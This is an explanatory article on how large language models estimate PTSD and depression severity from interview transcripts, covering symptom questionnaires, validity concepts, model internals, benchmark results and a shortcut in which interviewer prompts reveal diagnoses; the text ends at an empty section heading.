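# What language models represent when they score PTSD and other mental health symptoms

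## How a language model turns a patient's words into a symptom score

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Researchers have begun to give language models patients' accounts of their lives and ask them to score the severity of each patient's post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or depression. Clinics with too few clinicians could use such scores to decide who needs an interview soonest. But the score alone doesn't show what in the patient's words produced it. To explore that question, a reader needs to know something about the disorders, the questionnaires used to judge the scores, and what happens inside a model between the words and the score.

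### PTSD, depression and their questionnaires

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow a traumatic event such as combat, an assault or a disaster. The American Psychiatric Association defines it in DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, published in 2013. A diagnosis requires exposure to such an event and symptoms from each of four groups that last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment. The PTSD Checklist for DSM-5 (PCL-5) is a self-report questionnaire with one item for each of the manual's 20 PTSD symptoms.

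| Symptom group | PCL-5 items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 5 | Unwanted memories, disturbing dreams, physical reactions to reminders |
| Avoidance | 2 | Avoiding memories and feelings about the event; avoiding people, places or situations that recall it |
| Negative changes in thinking and mood | 7 | Blame, loss of interest, feeling cut off from other people |
| Arousal and reactivity | 6 | Irritability, being on guard, startling easily, poor sleep |

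Respondents rate how much each symptom has bothered them over the past month, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), so totals run from 0 to 80. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies puts the cut-off for probable PTSD at 31 to 33 in its *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5*. It advises clinicians to choose a lower cut-off for screening and a higher one for a provisional diagnosis, and considers a structured clinical interview the gold standard for an actual diagnosis.

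The PCL, an older version of the checklist, follows the previous edition of the manual. It has 17 items scored 1 to 5, so total scores range from 17, for a person with no symptoms, to 85. LeardMann, McMaster and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist Instruments*, gave both versions to 1,921 US service members and veterans in one web survey. About 15 percent screened positive on each, and the two versions agreed well item by item. But of the 295 people who met the older definition on the older checklist, 60 did not meet the newer definition on the PCL-5.

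The usual questionnaire for depression is the PHQ-9, which has nine items, one for each diagnostic criterion. Patients rate how often each problem has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. The researchers also had a mental health professional interview 580 of the patients without seeing their questionnaires. Of the patients with major depression, 88 percent scored 10 or more. But major depression was rare in that sample, and of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had it, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had neither.

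### Why severity is a construct

Clinicians cannot observe the severity of PTSD directly, so they infer it from evidence such as reported nightmares, a flinch, and answers on a form. Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

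In the military survey, more people screened positive on whichever checklist came first, regardless of version. Their PTSD presumably did not ease in the time it took to click through some twenty web pages, so the change was in their answers rather than in the attribute being measured. Interviews do not provide a single standard for checking those answers either. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* cites a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people in which a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more caught 88 percent of current depressive episodes when the reference was a semi-structured interview, and between 67 and 75 percent when it was a fully structured one. The questionnaire's apparent accuracy depended on which kind of interview the researchers used as the reference, even though the cut-off was the same.

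Cronbach and Meehl compare the situation to the early history of the thermometer. People first trusted the mercury column because it rose when things felt hotter. Later, they found that observers agreed more closely about the column than about how hot things felt, that melting points were nearly constant on it, and that a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. The thermometer then replaced touch as the standard for judging temperature. A language model's score might one day replace the questionnaire in the same way, but it would need similar evidence beyond its agreement with the questionnaire.

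### From an interview sentence to a number

Suppose a man who worked at a disaster site says in an interview, "I still take the long way round so I don't see the site." His statement is close to the PCL-5 item on avoiding external reminders. But he doesn't say how often he makes the detour or how much it bothers him, which he would rate on the questionnaire, so the person or model scoring his statement has to estimate both.

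*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), for example, used recorded interviews of World Trade Center responders. Participants sat in a private room and spoke their answers to questions on a screen. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, converted the recordings into text. This step can introduce errors, and Kaliosis and colleagues warn in particular about lost negations. If the "don't" were lost from the example, the man would appear to take the long way round in order to see the site.

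A transcript also leaves out the patient's voice and face. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared models working from transcripts with clinicians who watched videos of the same three simulated interviews. On signs that require observation, such as blunted emotional expression or restlessness, GPT-5.1 returned "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases. That was never the clinicians' most common rating for any of these signs. Some PTSD items, such as being jumpy or on guard, plausibly also involve behavior that a clinician could see.

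The researchers then put instructions, called a prompt, before the transcript. One version used by Kaliosis and colleagues contains the task, a scale from 0 ("not at all severe") to 4 ("extreme severity"), and short definitions of four symptom groups: re-experiencing, avoidance, dysphoria and hyperarousal. These groups are similar but not identical to those in DSM-5. Avoidance, for instance, is "efforts to avoid thoughts, feelings, or external reminders associated with the trauma". The model has to return a reason and a score for each group, and the researchers combine the four scores into a total. With a shorter version, the model has to return only a single number between 17 and 85, the range of the older PCL.

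A model does not necessarily apply a definition given in its prompt. When Lenz and colleagues added the definitions from a psychiatric rating manual to their prompts, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.72, but the average accuracy over ten models fell from 0.63 to 0.61.

Software then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example sentence becomes about fourteen tokens, with "don't" typically split in two. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned in training. For Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that Kaliosis and colleagues used heavily, each list has 8,192 numbers. At first, the list for "site" is the same whether the text is about a disaster, a campsite or a building project.

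The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in this model. Each layer does two things. An attention step copies information into a token's list from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's list separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there. With *x* for a token's list on entering layer *l*, and *a* and *m* for what the attention and feed-forward steps contribute,

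$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

An activation is the list of numbers at a given token and layer. The residual stream is the running total that every layer adds to. Because it is a sum, much later layers can still use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between cancels it.

By the middle layers, the activation at "site" can therefore contain information about far more than the word itself. It can include information from "long way round" and "don't see" in the same sentence, and from the definition of avoidance in the prompt, because the prompt comes first and tokens draw only on what precedes them. Researchers can examine whether the activation represents something like "a place this man avoids because of a trauma" by using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations.

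The model converts the final activation at the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains roughly 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1. Kaliosis and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. If the prompt requires a reason before the score, the model writes the reason token by token, and those tokens become part of the input from which it computes the score. The model produces a "3" for avoidance the same way it produces any other token, as a likely continuation of the text so far. It has no separate mechanism for measuring severity.

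### Zero-shot and supervised scoring

This method is called zero-shot because the prompt includes no patients with known scores. Anything the model contributes about PTSD comes from its general training on text and from the instructions. In the few-shot variant used by Kaliosis and colleagues, the prompt includes three patients with known scores.

The older approach is supervised. Researchers collect transcripts from many people who have also filled in the questionnaire, then fit a formula that predicts the questionnaire total from the language. The comparison model in the PTSD work passes each transcript through RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, without changing RoBERTa. A regression then predicts the PCL total from a weighted sum of the resulting activations, and training chooses the weights that minimize the squared error against the real totals. In *Replicability and Validity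 of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, the developers built their models on data from 1,437 people and publicly registered them before testing them on 346 new participants, so no one could adjust a model after seeing the test results.

A supervised model will use any feature of the language that correlates with PCL answers in its training group, whether or not that feature is related to PTSD. A zero-shot model has not been fitted to PCL answers, so any agreement with them is more surprising. It is not wholly independent of the PCL, however, because the shorter prompt names the questionnaire and its range, and some versions list its items or describe the usual distribution of scores.

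### Two measures of agreement

Researchers mostly judge a model's scores by two statistics. Pearson correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the model's score and the reference, in points, ignoring whether the model was too high or too low. Take four patients with known totals on the older PCL, and two imaginary models:

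| | PCL total | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Ben | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Carl | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Dina | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| Correlation with PCL | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error | | 15 | 10 |

Model A scores every patient 15 points too high, but its correlation is still perfect because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the scores move together. Model B's correlation depends on how far each score is from its average. The patients' PCL totals average 40 and differ from that average by −20, −10, 10 and 20 points. Model B's scores also average 40 and differ from it by −10, −20, 20 and 10 points. Multiplying each patient's two differences gives 200 every time, for a total of 800. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for each set of scores, and the square root of the product of these two sums is also 1,000. Dividing 800 by 1,000 gives a correlation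 of 0.8.

Model A has the better correlation but the larger error, which can matter to a patient. With a PCL cut-off of 44, Model A wrongly flags Ben, while Model B places all four people on the correct side. A low error can also be misleading. A model that gave everyone a 40, regardless of what they said, would have an MAE of 15, the same as Model A. In a group where most people have few symptoms, a constant low guess can look quite accurate.

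### Three kinds of validity

Both statistics compare the model with one reference. Testing construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure, requires a wider set of comparisons. Psychologists commonly distinguish three kinds.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct: the PCL-5, for example, correlates at .84 to .87 with other measures of PTSD symptoms in the studies that *The German version of the Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist for DSM-5 (PCL-5)* reviews. Discriminant validity is the absence of strong agreement with measures of other things, so that a PTSD score should follow PTSD answers more closely than it follows alcohol use or general low mood. Criterion validity is a relation to some outcome outside the test, such as whether people with higher PTSD scores later need more mental health care. (Usage varies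 here; Kroenke and colleagues apply the term to agreement with a diagnostic interview.)

The demand for discriminant evidence goes back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other traits. Its classic case is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only .23 to .31 and, on the whole, correlated more highly with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was little sign that it measured a separate ability.

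Campbell and Fiske also argued that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. When the same person fills in two checklists, the scores will agree partly because both are checklists. PTSD and depression checklists also overlap in content, since the PCL-5 and the PHQ-9 both include poor sleep, poor concentration and loss of interest. The scores of a model that measured only general distress would still correlate with PCL-5 scores.

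### What researchers can examine, and in which models

Researchers can study what a model's score reflects through its outputs, its written reasons or its activations. Outputs are the scores for many patients and many versions of the prompt, and researchers need nothing else from the model to assess correlation, error and all three kinds of validity. Written reasons are the explanations a model gives with a score, for instance that the man reports detours to avoid a place. They are easy to read and check against the transcript, but they are also generated text, and a plausible explanation may leave out what actually affected the score. Activations are the intermediate results of the model's computation. They consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers per token, so researchers need further methods to find out what, if anything, a pattern in them represents.

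The models also differ in how much of their internal workings outsiders can examine. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine every step from tokens to output. Meta publishes the weights of Llama-3.1, so anyone with sufficient hardware can run the model, record its activations and change them midway. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are also public. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private, and outsiders send text to its servers and get text back. They can study the model's scores and any reasons it writes in its answers, but only OpenAI or someone it grants access to can record or change its activations. GPT-5 also generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, but OpenAI does not release the raw text of this reasoning.

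Outside researchers can study a closed model only through its behaviour, and that behaviour may change because the provider can update the model without notice. Kaliosis and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service between August and December 2025, and they published those dates and the exact model version so that others would know which GPT-5 they had tested.

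## What performance tests of PTSD scoring have found

Kaliosis and colleagues gave eleven language models the same 1,437 interviews and compared each model's scores with the participants' own PCL totals. The participants were responders to the World Trade Center attacks of September 11, 2001, who attend a health program at Stony Brook University in New York. About 93 percent were men, and their average age was 58.

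The responders answered broad questions on a screen, such as how they were, how their family was, and what the three worst things to happen to them in the past five years had been. Nobody asked them about each PTSD symptom. The average recording lasted seven and a half minutes and came to about 700 words. A responder with frequent nightmares could easily spend that time on other subjects, and then neither a person nor a model could detect the nightmares from the transcript. So even an ideal model would probably have fallen well short of perfect agreement.

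The paper is also unclear about which checklist the participants filled in. Even its latest version refers in places to the PCL-5 but describes a 17-item questionnaire, which is the older PCL. The results are best read as agreement with the older checklist.

### Correlations and errors

The table gives results for the prompt that defines four symptom groups and includes no example patients. For comparison, the first row shows the error from predicting the sample's average PCL total for everyone, and the second shows the supervised RoBERTa model's results. The last column gives the error after a statistical correction, explained below.

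| | Correlation with PCL | Mean absolute error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | – | 8.94 | – |
| Supervised RoBERTa model | .421 | 8.01 | – |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .426 | 10.95 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | .426 | 13.80 | 8.45 |
| gpt-oss 120B | .366 | 10.03 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .368 | 11.45 | 8.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .331 | 13.66 | 9.23 |
| o3-mini | .383 | 8.81 | 8.85 |
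| GPT-5 | .441 | 7.89 | 8.49 |

GPT-5 did best on both measures, but the agreement is modest. Its scores account for roughly a fifth of the variation in PCL totals (the squared correlation is about .19), and its average error is only about one point smaller than the error from giving everyone the same score.

Most of the other language models had larger errors than the constant guess, even though their correlations show that they put people in a partly correct order. Like the imaginary Model A, which scored everyone 15 points too high, they gave scores that were too high or too low overall, or spread too widely or too narrowly.

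Llama's score rose from .316 with 8 billion parameters to .426 with 70 billion, but did not improve further with 405 billion. The supervised model came close to GPT-5, although it has 355 million parameters and the researchers trained only about a thousand of them on PCL scores.

It's unclear whether GPT-5 improved when the prompt included three patients with known scores. The paper gives GPT-5's correlation with these examples as .475 in a figure and .438 in a table, and the latest version hasn't resolved the difference. In the first version, .475 was the only correlation in the main comparison that differed significantly from the supervised model's. If .438 is correct, the examples didn't help, and the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-5 tracked the PCL more closely than the much smaller supervised model did.

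### What context in the prompt changes

The researchers used Llama-3.1 70B to test how much the instructions matter. They tried 32 combinations, varying which pieces of context they included, whether they gave example patients, and whether they used the four-group prompt or the shorter one that asks for a single total.

With the four-group prompt and no added context, the correlation was .407 and the error was 13.91. Adding definitions of the symptom groups improved these to .426 and 10.95. Listing the 17 checklist items helped a little less. Including the interview questions gave a correlation of .417 but raised the error to 16.77. Combining the questions with the definitions and a request for evidence made both measures worse than with no added context. The single-total prompt mostly gave higher correlations. Its correlation rose from .443 to .470 when the researchers told the model that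 the interviews were about life after the attacks.

Telling a model the usual range of scores can reduce its error without improving its correlation. The researchers told the model that most people score between 17 and 30 and that scores above 50 are rare. With the four-group prompt, this cut the error from 13.91 to 9.62 and left the correlation unchanged at .407. The added text describes only where people in this population usually score and gives no information about individual patients. A clinic that compared the two prompts by error alone would wrongly conclude that the second made the model much better at telling patients apart.

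The highest correlation among the 32 combinations was .478, from the single-total prompt with the score distribution and three example patients. Some of its lead is probably luck, because the researchers compared all the combinations on the same people. The supervised model avoided this problem in a preregistered test on 346 new participants. *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports a correlation of .38 with PCL scores in that test, a little below the .42 that Kaliosis and colleagues report for the supervised model. The best of the 32 prompts would need the same kind of test before anyone relied on its exact correlation.

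### Rescaling and averaging

The correction in the last column of the table is called predictive redistribution. After a square-root transformation that evens out the spread of the scores, it shifts and stretches a model's predictions until they have the same average and spread as the real PCL totals. If a model's predictions have mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and the real totals have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each prediction $\hat y$ becomes

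$$\hat y_{\text{new}} = \frac{\hat y - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\,\sigma + \mu$$

For the imaginary Model A, this formula would subtract 15 from every score and reduce the error to zero. Model B's error would stay at 10, because its scores already had the right average and spread but were wrong for individuals.

Real models make both kinds of error. Rescaling reduced Llama-3.1 70B's error from 10.95 to 8.25 and, in the version with three example patients, GPT-4o-mini's from 22.75 to 9.37. Correlations changed only slightly. GPT-5's error rose from 7.89 to 8.49. Rescaling can increase error when a model's estimates are close to the average, because spreading them out also enlarges their mistakes. The researchers accept this risk because such estimates rarely cross a diagnostic cut-off such as 44, so severe cases go unflagged.

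Rescaling can also make a poor model look adequate. The 70-billion Llama without instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, had a correlation of .147 and an error of 31.79. Rescaling reduced the error to 9.42, close to that of several much better models, though the correlation was still below .2. The method also requires the average and spread of PCL totals in the population, and Kaliosis and colleagues warn against using it where these are unknown. A clinic with no questionnaire data on its own patients would not have these figures.

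The strongest agreement in the study, a correlation of about .57, came from averaging GPT-5's single-total scores with the supervised model's. Averages of very similar models gained little. The reason is visible in the formula for the correlation of an average. If two sets of scores have the same spread, correlate with the PCL at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and correlate with each other at $r_{12}$, their average correlates with the PCL at

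$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r_{12}}}$$

The large gain from combining GPT-5 with the supervised model suggests that the two draw on rather different information in the transcripts, because averaging two models helps more when they are less correlated with each other. For example, if two models each correlate with the PCL at .45, their average correlates with it at .47 when the models correlate with each other at .8, and at .56 when they correlate at .3. Some of what the supervised model adds could be specific to this group of responders, since it learned from their PCL answers.

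### The comparison with human raters

Two people also read 187 of the transcripts and estimated each participant's PTSD severity. Their estimates correlated with the PCL at .44. On the same transcripts, the supervised model reached .45, Llama-3.1 70B .53 and GPT-5 .59. GPT-5's lead over the raters was clear (p = .001), while Llama's was barely significant (p = .049). All three models did better on these transcripts than in the table above, which covers all 1,437 people, so only their results on these 187 are comparable with the raters' .44.

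The raters were graduate students in clinical psychology with training in diagnostic interviewing, and a licensed psychologist supervised them, though the paper's discussion calls them trained psychologists. Before they started, they practised on 70 other interviews and saw the real PCL total after each one. The zero-shot models had no such practice, which makes GPT-5's result more impressive.

The two raters agreed with each other almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of .96, where 1 is complete agreement), so random inconsistency can't explain why they agreed so much less with the PCL. Missing information is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5 found more PCL-related information in the same transcripts. The raters seem to have shared a way of judging severity that differed from how participants rated themselves.

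The raters were not necessarily wrong, because accuracy was measured against self-report, not a clinical diagnosis. If a participant understated his symptoms on the PCL and a rater recognized their severity from what he said, the rater's estimate was counted as less accurate. GPT-5 was better at estimating what people would report on the PCL, but determining whether it was also better at assessing PTSD would require a comparison with diagnostic interviews.

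A psychiatrist working from text alone also has limited accuracy. *Interdisciplinary approach to identify language markers for post-traumatic stress disorder* used interviews with 148 people exposed to the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015. A clinical psychiatrist who read only the transcripts identified PTSD with an AUC (area under the curve) of .72, and a machine-learning model built on language features reached .69. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disorder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

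### Negative affect, diagnoses and costs of care

Kaliosis and colleagues also checked whether the models might be scoring negative affect rather than PTSD. Negative affect is the general tendency to feel distressed, afraid or guilty, and it is common in PTSD but also in many other conditions. Among the 705 participants with a measure of negative affect, the language-based scores correlated with the PCL at .634. Negative affect correlated less strongly with both, at .384 with the language-based scores and .498 with the PCL.

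A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would still agree among people with the same level of a third. It removes the part of the agreement that runs through negative affect and then adjusts for the variation that is left:

$$\frac{.634 - (.384 \times .498)}{\sqrt{(1 - .384^2)(1 - .498^2)}} = \frac{.443}{.801} = .553$$

Most of the agreement remains, so these scores don't seem to be just a measure of negative affect. This is the best discriminant evidence in the study, but a short questionnaire measures negative affect imperfectly, and the calculation removes only what the questionnaire captured. Any distress it missed still contributes to the .553. The calculation also doesn't separate PTSD from depression, since the two share more than negative feelings.

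The other discriminant comparison, with alcohol use, is an easier test to pass. Many people who drink heavily aren't especially distressed, so even a score that measured only general distress could have only a weak correlation with drinking.

To test criterion validity, the researchers used clinicians' diagnoses of attack-related PTSD from health records. These diagnoses add a judgment other than the patient's own, but they could date from any time since September 2001. Someone who had severe PTSD in 2003 and recovered would still count as a case, even if a low score was correct on the day of the interview. In a published comparison of this kind, the supervised model's scores had an AUC of .76 for PTSD diagnosis in the 346 new participants, compared with .61 for a prediction from demographics and trauma exposure. So the participants' language contained information about diagnosis that their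 demographics and trauma exposure did not.

The same records include the cost of each participant's mental health care. In the new sample, each increase of one standard deviation in the supervised model's score was associated with $696.50 more in spending. Kaliosis and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's scores improve predictions when the questionnaire scores are already available, a property psychologists call incremental validity. They found that the scores improved predictions of both later traumatic distress and mental health spending.

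This is useful evidence because a model that only reproduced the questionnaire with noise would add no information. But patients also spend money on care for depression, grief and marital trouble, so better predictions of spending don't show that the extra information concerns PTSD. The timing is also uncertain, because the paper describes the result as forecasting but defines spending as the total over the previous 12 months. If those months came before the interview, participants may have talked about treatment they were already receiving, and a model could use that to estimate the cost.

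### Moderate symptoms and depression in the DAIC-WOZ interviews

*Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews* (Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2025) shows more about where the errors fall. It used a different set of interviews, DAIC-WOZ, which covers 189 people. People behind the scenes operated a virtual interviewer that started with small talk and moved on to questions about distress. The researchers kept only the participants' side of the conversation and asked Llama-3.1 405B to decide whether each person had PTSD, using a prompt that lists the DSM-5 symptom criteria. The reference was again self-report, this time the civilian version of the older PCL, on which 56 of the 189 people counted as having PTSD.

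The model was more accurate when symptom totals were very low or very high. Without examples in the prompt, it correctly classified 89 percent of people without PTSD whose totals were 17 to 19, but only 56 percent of those whose totals were 31 to 56. It identified everyone with PTSD whose total was 63 or more. When the prompt included two example patients, the model still identified nearly all the PTSD cases, but it correctly classified only 22 percent of the people without PTSD in the 31 to 56 range. The choice of examples may have contributed to these false positives, since one was the highest-scoring person with PTSD, the other was one of the lowest-scoring people without it, and neither was a borderline case.

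Some mistakes in the middle of the range are hard to avoid, because the reference is uncertain there. People with PTSD had PCL totals as low as 39, and people without it had totals as high as 56, so two people with the same total could have different labels. But a screening tool is most useful for people in this range, since a clinician hardly needs help to recognize someone with a total of 80.

The zero-shot model's estimated probability of PTSD correlated with the PCL total at .67. In the World Trade Center study, the correlation was .43 for a Llama model of the same size. The two figures come from different tasks, but the interviews probably explain much of the gap, because Ellie's questions covered symptoms and those in the Stony Brook screen mostly didn't. The mix of people also affects the correlation, which tends to be higher in a group with many severe cases and many people without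 symptoms than in one where most people score low.

The zero-shot model's F1 was also higher among people with depression (.86) than among people without it (.42). F1 combines the share of true cases that a model catches with the share of its positive calls that are correct. Every other method Chen and colleagues tried, including small models trained on the labels, also had a higher F1 among people with depression. The abstract of the January 2026 version still uses a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

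PTSD was more severe in the people who also had depression. Their median PCL total was 59.5, compared with 49.5 for people who had PTSD alone. The researchers point to this difference as a possible explanation for the results, which could also arise if the models detected depression and labeled it PTSD.

F1 also depends on how common PTSD is in each group. Suppose 80 of 100 depressed people have PTSD, compared with 15 of 100 people without depression. If a model detects 80 percent of PTSD cases and wrongly flags 25 percent of people without PTSD in both groups, its F1 is about 0.86 for the depressed group and 0.50 for the other.

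| | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with depression | 64 | 16 | 5 | .86 |
| 100 people without depression | 12 | 3 | about 21 | .50 |

This hypothetical model treats the two groups identically, yet its F1 scores differ almost as much as the real ones. The study's figures show that a positive result is less reliable for someone who isn't depressed, which matters to clinics. To show that depression itself changes how the model classifies people, researchers would have to compare people with equally severe PTSD and report missed cases and false alarms separately for each group.

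### Evaluations for other disorders

Some evaluations for other disorders compare model scores with ratings by trained staff instead of self-report. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open-weight models on interviews with 373 people, using researchers' ratings of the severity and frequency of 15 kinds of symptom. The most accurate model, Llama-3.3 70B, identified 93 percent of people at high risk but correctly cleared only 58 percent of the others. In over half of the 15 cases with the largest disagreements, it had treated an ordinary experience, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as a symptom. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2026) used o3-mini to estimate scores on a 24-item psychiatric rating scale for patients at risk of schizophrenia.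 The model's totals correlated with the actual ratings at .58 when the transcripts came from semi-structured symptom interviews and at .39 when they came from open conversations. From the open conversations, it especially underestimated anxiety, depression and guilt, which patients often don't mention until an interviewer asks.

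## Why accurate scores do not show what a model measures

Kaliosis and colleagues state that their study does not address how the models represent PTSD or arrive at their scores. Testing more people would have made the correlations more precise but would not have answered either question, because many different ways of producing a score can lead to the same correlation.

### The argument

Different procedures can produce scores that agree equally well with a questionnaire in one group of people. One model might respond to nightmares and avoidance, another to how unhappy a person sounds, and another to the questions the interviewer chose to ask. Agreement in that group therefore can't show which procedure a model follows. This matters to a clinic because the procedures give different scores when the population, the interview or the wording of the prompt changes.

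*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what interpretability research can prove, calls a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish an "equivalence class". To narrow the set, researchers need evidence from cases where the hypotheses predict different results.

Real models seem to fit both premises. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, built 880 depression scorers from eleven open-weight models by varying the prompt, the answer format and the way of computing a score. All 880 scored the DAIC-WOZ interviews, and Lin compared the results with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its item on suicidal thoughts. Two scorers had almost the same AUC (.81 and .80), but out of 100 people like these participants, one would flag 24 as depressed and the other would flag 80.

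Much of that difference comes from where each scorer's scores fall relative to the cut-off. So Lin also had each scorer select the same number of people, taking those it scored highest. Pairs of reasonably accurate scorers (AUC of .70 or more) still disagreed on 18 percent of participants on average, so about 30 percent of the people selected by one scorer were not selected by the other. Some of this disagreement may be noise, but equally accurate scorers can clearly use different procedures.

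The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In some prompts the model answered with a letter, where A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the letters has no clinical meaning, but it changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. The models in Lin's study had at most 21 billion parameters and did not reason in writing before they answered, so larger models may be less sensitive to such changes.

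### Two scorers with the same correlation

Suppose that scorer A tracks PTSD severity, imperfectly, with a correlation of .49. Scorer B tracks only general distress, with a correlation of .70. In the clinic where researchers test them, distress and PTSD severity also correlate at .70. Scorer B's correlation with PTSD severity is then

$$r_{B,\text{PTSD}} = r_{B,\text{distress}} \times r_{\text{distress},\text{PTSD}} = .70 \times .70 = .49$$

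The two scorers look equally good, and a second clinic adopts them. Many of its patients are very distressed because of bereavement, depression or chronic pain but do not have PTSD, so distress correlates with PTSD severity at only .30 there.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Distress and PTSD severity | .70 | .30 |
| Scorer A and PTSD severity | .49 | .49 |
| Scorer B and PTSD severity | .49 | .21 |

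If the second clinic used scorer B to decide who needs a trauma assessment soonest, it would often put the wrong people first.

The calculation assumes that all the relationships are linear and that, among equally distressed people, scorer B's scores are unrelated to PTSD. It also assumes that each scorer correlates with its own target as strongly in the second clinic as in the first. This favors scorer A, because correlations usually shrink when people in a group differ little in severity. A real model could respond to both PTSD and distress. Its correlation would then fall by less than scorer B's, and a clinic might not notice the drop.

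### A shortcut in the interviewer's questions

One real case comes from DAIC-WOZ, where an operator chooses what Ellie, the virtual interviewer, says from a set of 191 prompts. Several teams had reported that models detected depression better when given Ellie's side of the conversation as well as the participant's, and they attributed the improvement to the added context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that Ellie's prompts revealed which participants were depressed.

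They trained two kinds of model on 107 interviews and evaluated them on 35 others, 12 of which were with depressed people. One was a Longformer, a language model designed for long documents. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which learns from the words that occur in each interview and ignores their order. They made two versions of each, one given only the participant's words and the other given only Ellie's. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups.

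| | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | .72 | .84 |
| GCN | .85 | .88 |

The models given only Ellie's words did at least as well as those given everything the participant said. The exact gaps deserve little weight, since in a group of 35 they amount to one person for the GCN and four for the Longformer. But it is remarkable that Ellie's words were enough at all. The researchers then exploited this shortcut by counting someone as depressed only if both GCNs classified them as depressed. This reached .90, the highest result anyone had reported for this dataset from text alone.

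The GCN also estimates how strongly each word points to depression, so the researchers could see where in the interviews the words it relied on appeared. In the participant version, these words were scattered throughout. In the Ellie version, they mostly clustered in one stretch after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Ellie might ask anyone about a previous diagnosis, but a yes led to more specific questions, which a model could learn to recognise. The Longformer still reached .84 when trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts, compared with .60 when trained on only the first half.

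These follow-up questions contain information about the participant, because people with a history of treatment are more likely to be depressed now. But the operator had already obtained that information by asking. If staff at a clinic asked everyone the same questions, the cue would disappear.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked for the effect in two more datasets. E-DAIC is an extension of DAIC-WOZ in which Ellie runs automatically, and ANDROIDS is a set of Italian interviews with 116 people. On ANDROIDS, a Longformer reached .98 from the interviewer's words and .79 from the participants'.

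That .98 may not come entirely from the interviewer's questions. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, the researchers used software to transcribe whatever it heard between the participant's turns and treated the result as the interviewer's speech. One E-DAIC excerpt attributes "Thanks for watching!" to the interviewer, which is presumably a transcription error.

The shortcut also helped less on test interviews that were not used to choose the models' settings. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the GCN that used Ellie's words scored .62, down from .88 on the earlier evaluation set and slightly above the .59 of the version that used participants' words. The Longformer scored lower with Ellie's words (.53) than with the participants' (.68). On the E-DAIC test set, Ellie's words gave the higher score (.56, compared with .40 for the participants'). The effect appears in three datasets, but its size in new interviews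 is uncertain.

Zero-shot models seem much less prone to this shortcut, probably because they were never trained on which questions go with which diagnosis. When Lin gave them only the interviewer's speech, the median AUC was .59, not far above chance. The World Trade Center responders had no interviewer who could follow up, so the scores in that study can't depend on this cue.

### How far better performance tests can go

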